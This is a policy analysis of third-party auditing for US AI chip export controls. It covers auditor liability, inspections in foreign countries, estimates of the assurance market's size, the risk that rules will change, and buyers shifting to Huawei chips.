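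However, the proposed penalty is for failing to carry out the audit plan, so an inspector who made every planned visit but ignored a room full of replicas might escape it.

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligence. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, so it could largely ignore its mistakes. He notes that similar claims against credit rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results. With chips, it is also unclear who would sue. A lender that relied on a careless report might, but the main harm is to US security, so the punishment would probably have to come from BIS. It could fine a careless auditor, bar it from further audits and refer deliberate lies to prosecutors.

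Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that someone is still liable. A chip auditor who tested a proper sample, reported problems on time and was fooled by a good forgery would deserve that protection, but one who skipped the tests would not.

A clean audit also shouldn't excuse the exporter. If it did, the exporter would want the auditor least likely to find problems. The clothing industry has faced this problem with private factory inspections. Terwindt and Saage-Maass (2016), in *Liability of Social Auditors in the Textile Industry*, call such audits "at best a diagnostic tool" and argue that workers also need trade unions and effective state inspections. Chip audits have no equivalent of these workers, who see what happens in the factory every day. Rewarding data center employees who report missing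 servers could partly fill that gap.

### Working under another country's law

US officials have to arrange an inspection of a data center in Johor in advance. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS notifies foreign governments, companies or both before a check, and works with US embassies and host governments to schedule it. A dishonest owner may therefore have time to prepare.

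A private auditor could arrive without warning if the owner had agreed to this in the chip contract. But the auditor has no power to force entry and no diplomatic protection. If the owner refuses entry, the most practical penalty is for BIS to stop further shipments. This penalty should be automatic because BIS has been slow to act on failed checks.

The host country may also restrict what an auditor can tell a foreign government. Customer names and login records could fall under privacy or state-secrecy laws, and local employees would face the most risk because they live there. The danger is probably greatest in China, which could treat reporting to BIS as helping a hostile power. It should be smaller in Malaysia, where officials have themselves been looking for evidence about Speedmatrix.

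Host governments could accredit the same auditors and receive the same reports as BIS. The reports would have to reach both at the same time, or an official could warn a favored company before BIS acted. Auditors could also limit their reports to agreed facts, such as how many chips they tested and how many were missing.

The auditor's nationality also matters. A host government may be more willing to admit SGS, which is Swiss, or Bureau Veritas, which is French, than an American firm, but BIS would find the European firms harder to punish. For H200 exports to China, BIS accepts only laboratories headquartered in the US. Applying the same condition to auditors abroad would exclude all three inspection companies that Aarne and Grunewald name.

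## How large could the market become, and does the cybersecurity comparison hold?

US export controls could probably support a market worth between $90 million and $1 billion a year for checking AI chips and their users. Even the higher figure is about 0.4% of what the world spends on cybersecurity. Published forecasts for AI assurance reach as high as $276 billion by 2030, but they mostly cover other things.

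Cybersecurity shows that rules can create work for auditors, but it is a poor guide to how large this market could become. Export controls apply to far fewer companies than cybersecurity rules do, and most of the harm from a diverted chip falls on someone other than the company paying for the check.

### What the published forecasts count

The $276 billion figure comes from a model by Juniper Ventures, a venture capital firm. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) used it to argue that the British government should invest in AI assurance technology. The model covers products for aligning AI systems with their developers' goals, protecting them from attack, auditing them, managing their risks, and identifying AI-generated content and AI agents. Export checks would be a small part of that market, and much of the rest is technology that nobody yet sells at scale.

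Juniper put the market at $1.6 billion in 2023. To reach $276 billion in 2030, it would have to grow every year by a factor of:

(276 / 1.6)^(1/7) ≈ 2.09

So the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. It would then be most of the way to the $322 billion that Upadhyay and colleagues forecast for all information security in 2029.

The British figures are much lower. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, which the government's technology department (DSIT) commissioned, estimates that AI assurance contributes £1.01 billion to the British economy and could contribute £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing as it has over the last five years.

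These figures are for gross value added, which is a company's output minus the goods and services it buys from others. An audit firm that charges £1 million and spends £300,000 on software and cloud computing adds £700,000. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) describes the £1 billion as revenue, which would understate the size of the British market. BCS's *What is AI assurance* correctly calls it gross value added and reports that the suppliers employ about 12,572 people. That is about £80,000 of value added per worker, which is plausible for professional services.

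In the most recent forecast, published in August, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would spend $2.8 billion on "securing AI" in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The forecast covers software and platforms, such as tools that control how employees use AI, so it would exclude an auditor's fee for visiting a data center. Almost half of the 2027 total is in a category called "other". Commercial forecasters also disagree with each other. Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends* forecasts that a neighboring market will reach $7.44 billion by 2030, about one thirty-seventh of Juniper's figure for the same year.

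| Source | Forecast | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | $276 billion in 2030 | World market for five kinds of technology, many still undeveloped | 109% |
| Frontier Economics | £6.53 billion in 2035 | Value added in Britain | About 18%, counting from 2024 |
| Gartner | $4.8 billion in 2027 | World spending on software to secure AI | 69% in 2027 |
| Grand View Research | $7.44 billion in 2030 | World market for managing AI trust, risk and security | 21.6% |

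Adding these figures would count some products more than once, since a tool that protects an AI agent could appear in all four. Comparing them is also unreliable. The British figure of £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion, or roughly 80% of Juniper's figure for the whole world a year earlier. Britain surely doesn't have that large a share of the market, so the two figures must cover different things. One likely reason is that only 84 of the 524 British suppliers specialize in AI assurance, while the rest include larger businesses that also do other work.

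The growth rate matters more than the starting point. If Juniper's $1.6 billion grew at the British rate, it would reach only about $5 billion by 2030. Juniper's forecast implies a market of about $14.5 billion in 2026, five times Gartner's figure. Because Gartner uses a narrower definition, its lower figure doesn't refute Juniper's forecast of $276 billion, but it gives that forecast little support.

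### An estimate from below

None of these headline figures separates out export controls. One could estimate that part by listing the required work and pricing it.

Suppose there are ten million controlled AI chips outside the United States, a round number used for illustration. That many H100s would draw up to seven gigawatts. Suppose also that 500 companies operate the chips in the low case and 1,000 in the high case.

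| Work | Low case, per year | High case, per year |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | $25 million, at $2.50 a chip | $250 million, at $25 a chip |
| Ping-based verification | $2.5 million for landmarks | $12.5 million for landmarks |
| Customer checks | $10 million: 100 customers per operator at $200 each | $200 million: 200 customers per operator at $1,000 each |
| Compute audits | $25 million, at $50,000 per operator | $300 million, at $300,000 per operator |
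| Legal work | $25 million, at $50,000 per operator | $250 million, at $250,000 per operator |
| **Total** | **$87.5 million** | **$1.01 billion** |

The low estimate for inspections comes from Aarne and Grunewald. The high estimate is ten times theirs, because theirs looks low. The landmark costs come from Avellar and Grunewald, and the prices for the other three kinds of work are guesses. A small American defense contractor can expect to pay about $35,000 a year for its compulsory security certificate, so $50,000 to audit a company with thousands of chips is modest. Excluding legal advice, which isn't really assurance, the range is about $63 million to $760 million.

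In both cases, roughly 70% of the total depends on the number of operators. If the same companies bought another ten million chips, spending would rise by less than 30%. For a firm considering this market, the number of companies that need an audit therefore matters more than the number of chips Nvidia sells.

Both totals are tiny compared with cybersecurity spending. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects worldwide security spending to grow 12.7% in 2026, and that increase works out to about $1 billion every two weeks.

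A much higher estimate is possible. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal expects a full assurance program to cost a "single-digit percent" of a large AI project's total cost of ownership. Ten million chips at $50,000 each would cost $500 billion, or $100 billion a year over five years. At 1% to 9% of that annual cost, assurance would come to $1 billion to $9 billion a year, and more if the total included buildings and electricity.

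But that program includes biometric locks, background checks on staff and divided computer networks. These are mostly security measures, many of which an operator would need anyway to keep out thieves. The firm recommends the full program only for high-risk projects, and would profit if more projects adopted it. If a tenth of the chips needed the full program, the cost would be $100 million to $900 million a year, close to the range in the table.

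### Who bears the loss?

A company hit by ransomware loses its own files and customers. Diverting an AI chip, by contrast, mainly harms US security, and the companies that sold and operated the chip may profit.

Penalties can shift some of that harm to the companies. Alvarez & Marsal report that in February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million, the second-largest civil penalty in the agency's history, for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. They add that company leaders can face criminal charges and that shareholders may sue after an enforcement action.

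Suspicion can also cost a company money if its business partners pull back. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks. Suppose an honest neocloud sees a 2% chance each year that unfounded suspicion will lose it $50 million in business. An audit that cut that chance to 1% would be worth an expected $500,000 a year, more than the price in the high case.

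So an honest operator does have something to lose. An audit would protect it from suspicion, though, which makes the audit more like a SOC 2 report for a cautious customer than like antivirus software. A dishonest operator will buy an audit only if it has to or expects to fool the auditor.

### How many companies would buy?

CMMC was expected to cover about 76,000 defense contractors, so even 1,000 chip operators would be a very small market by comparison. If writing a standard and training assessors cost $20 million, an even split would come to about $260 per contractor, compared with $40,000 per chip operator in a market of 500.

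The November 2026 rule could bring in more buyers than the table assumes. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the market for renting computing power in Southeast Asia, and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. The second claim overstates how many data centers need a license, since only computing for customers from China and the other listed places counts toward the threshold. But operators who depend on those customers would lose much of their income if they dropped them, as DayOne dropped Speedmatrix, so they are the most likely buyers of a thorough audit.

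They are also the customers an auditor is most likely to lose. BIS could refuse their licenses however good their evidence is, and an operator that loses its main tenants may not need an auditor for long. At the low-risk end of the market, companies with US headquarters are exempt from the new license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries. That leaves operators with enough Chinese business to need evidence but not so much that BIS refuses them licenses, and nobody knows how many there are.

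Chip audits also lack the shared standards and accredited assessors that helped cybersecurity audits. Alvarez & Marsal planned to publish detailed guidance in the fall of 2026, but they think the scarcest resource is people who understand export law as well as AI security and cloud computing. Insurers are unlikely to help much. They can price the risk of hacking because it happens to thousands of companies, but known diversion cases are few and often involve deliberate wrongdoing, which policies usually exclude.

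### Free tools, and the firms entering anyway

Firms that sell location checks will have to compete with Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. Like commercial certificate authorities after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, they could survive by selling work that software can't do as cheaply, such as visiting sites, tracing a customer's owners and checking Nvidia's results.

GeoComply has entered the market despite this. The company is best known for checking that online gamblers are in a place where they may legally bet. Its *Location verification for export controls* describes a similar service for chips but names no chipmaker or data center that has bought it. The service uses the delay in a chip's replies to work out which country the chip is in, and it flags attempts to hide the chip's location.

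GeoComply can wait for customers because it already has a worldwide network and earns money from other industries. A startup might have to spend millions of dollars a year on landmarks before its first sale. GeoComply could also do well without replacing Nvidia's tool, for example if BIS wanted an independent company to time some of the replies.

Established companies have the same advantage in other parts of the market. Inspection companies already have staff in many countries, and accounting firms already audit data centers' security. Gartner expects big vendors to keep their lead in AI governance platforms, and large security companies to buy many of the startups entering other segments of AI security software. AI assurance will most likely become a new line of business for existing companies, and there may be few firms that only audit chips.

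### Can anyone build a business on these rules?

The Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it and says the rule "has never been enforced". A company that built a product to help customers comply would have had almost no time to sell it.

BIS sent a replacement rule to other agencies for review in early 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Alvarez & Marsal. In January, BIS had made it easier to sell the H200 to China, and that same week a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips meant for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial".

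Suppose a startup spends $5 million on a tool for one rule and expects to earn $2 million for each year the rule lasts. If the rule has a 30% chance of disappearing each year, the startup's expected earnings in millions of dollars are:

2 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 2 × 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 4.7

It would expect to lose money, but if the chance were 10%, it would expect to earn $18 million. The card networks' security standard has been in force since 2004 and can't be cancelled by an election.

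Operators have the same problem. Alvarez & Marsal expect a typical large project to need 12 to 36 months to set up a full assurance program and begin verified operation, several times as long as the Diffusion Rule lasted. An operator might reasonably put off spending until it sees whether BIS changes the 12,000,000 threshold after public comments close in January.

Morrison Foerster writes that BIS has expanded its controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022, but that the long-term trend is clear. If so, the safest products are those useful under almost any version of the rules, such as a register of chips or a record of who owns each customer. Lawyers are in a better position than toolmakers, because clients need new advice every time the rules change.

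### Smugglers adapt too

Cybersecurity companies can keep selling because attackers keep inventing new attacks. Chip smugglers also adapt, which gives auditors new ways of evading controls to look for. For example, a better location check would encourage more smugglers to rent chips through shell companies.

Export audit customers have different incentives from cybersecurity customers. A bank buys better fraud detection to catch thieves, while a neocloud that buys an export audit mostly wants to pass. The neocloud gains nothing by paying for a harder test unless BIS or a lender asks for one, so new smuggling methods will create demand only as fast as these institutions raise their standards.

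Unlike criminals who steal money and passwords, Chinese companies could also lose interest in smuggling chips. Chatham House points out that DeepSeek built a competitive model for much less than its American competitors spent, partly by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Better Chinese chips would also reduce the need for smuggled ones. But a loss of interest seems some way off, given how much Chinese companies are still paying to rent Nvidia's chips.

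### The case for the comparison

The bottom-up estimate could still be much too low. In the mid-1990s, the market for products sold only for security was worth a few hundred million dollars by a cautious estimate, about the same as the middle of the range for export checks. A cybersecurity forecast based on the work customers were paying for then would have missed nearly all of the market that later developed.

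Mandates were also important to security audits, which became routine despite the initial lack of private demand. Frontier Economics finds that buyers of AI assurance can't easily judge its quality, that some of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it, and that companies have trouble coordinating. Rules and accreditation can help with all three problems. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare AI standards to emissions limits, which led companies to invest heavily in cleaner technology.

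The best reason to expect a larger market is that several buyers could want the same evidence. A lender that accepts AI chips as security for a loan wants to know that the chips are still in the building. A hospital wants to know which program is reading its records, and a government department may want to know where a model came from. If one visit and one set of signed reports could satisfy BIS, a lender and a large customer, the operator would get more for its money, as a supplier does with a SOC 2 report.

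Avellar and Grunewald suggest that these methods could also help monitor future international agreements on AI, and that export controls offer a chance to test them. An agreement that covered every large data center would include American ones, which export controls mostly don't cover, so there would be many more sites to check. But rival governments would probably want their own officials or an international agency to do the inspections. Their inspections would create demand for cameras, seals and secure chips, though perhaps not for private auditors.

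These possibilities make it reasonable to expect some growth beyond the estimate. But most cybersecurity spending goes to protection, which nearly every business needs, whereas only a limited number of companies will ever operate thousands of AI chips. The British government has promoted AI assurance for years, yet *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) still found a range of factors limiting both supply and demand.

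### Which services depend most on export controls?

One way to rank the four services is to ask how many customers each would lose if the United States dropped its controls tomorrow.

Compute auditing would lose nearly all of them. Lenders might still pay someone to count the chips, but few people would need to know where every customer's parent company is headquartered.

Secure inference comes next, far behind. Attestation could support location checks and claims to the recommender-system exemption, but most current buyers want privacy or protection for their model weights.

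Model provenance would lose even less business, now that BIS has removed its control on weights. The order of secure inference and model provenance is debatable, since export controls bring very little business to either. Agent identity would lose almost nothing, because its customers are worried about fraud and hijacked agents. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls and hidden instructions.

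| Service | Dependence on export controls | What would raise demand | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute auditing | Nearly complete | BIS requires audits, or approves audited buyers faster | Free tools from chipmakers, looser rules, or operators dropping Chinese customers |
| Secure inference | Small | TEEs that can resist the machine's owner, and stricter privacy rules | A serious break-in, or cheaper ways to check which model answered |
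| Model provenance | Very small | Bans on models from certain countries, or a new control on weights | Free signing and scanning tools that buyers find good enough |
| Agent identity | Almost none | More agents that spend money or open accounts by themselves | Card networks and software companies including it in other products |

Compute auditing therefore has the clearest link to export controls and the fewest other sources of demand. An investor who wants to benefit from the growth of AI assurance in general would do better with agent identity or secure inference, where demand should continue even if US policy changes.

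### If buyers choose other chips

Foreign companies can also avoid US checks by buying chips that US suppliers don't control, most obviously from Huawei. Alvarez & Marsal report that Huawei had more than $127 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $27.5 billion on research and development. In April 2026, its cloud business began offering AI models as a service in nine more countries. They include Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, four of the five countries for which BIS added a license requirement in November.

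Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia on a large scale. It has announced a cluster of 500,000 AI processors for late 2026. Even if it sold all of them abroad, they would equal 5% of the ten million chips in the estimate, and probably a smaller share of the computing power. But the market has only 500 to 1,000 customers, so losing a few large ones could shrink it noticeably. If a quarter of the operators switched entirely to Huawei, auditors would lose about a quarter of their business.

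The price of an audit is unlikely to drive buyers away. In the high case, all the checks would cost $1 billion a year for ten million chips, which is $100 per chip, or 0.2% of the purchase price. Buyers have more reason to worry that Washington will change the rules after they have built a data center. Alvarez & Marsal warn that partners may choose a more predictable supplier even if its technology is worse, and Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control. An audit would do more to keep these buyers if passing it guaranteed them chips for several years.
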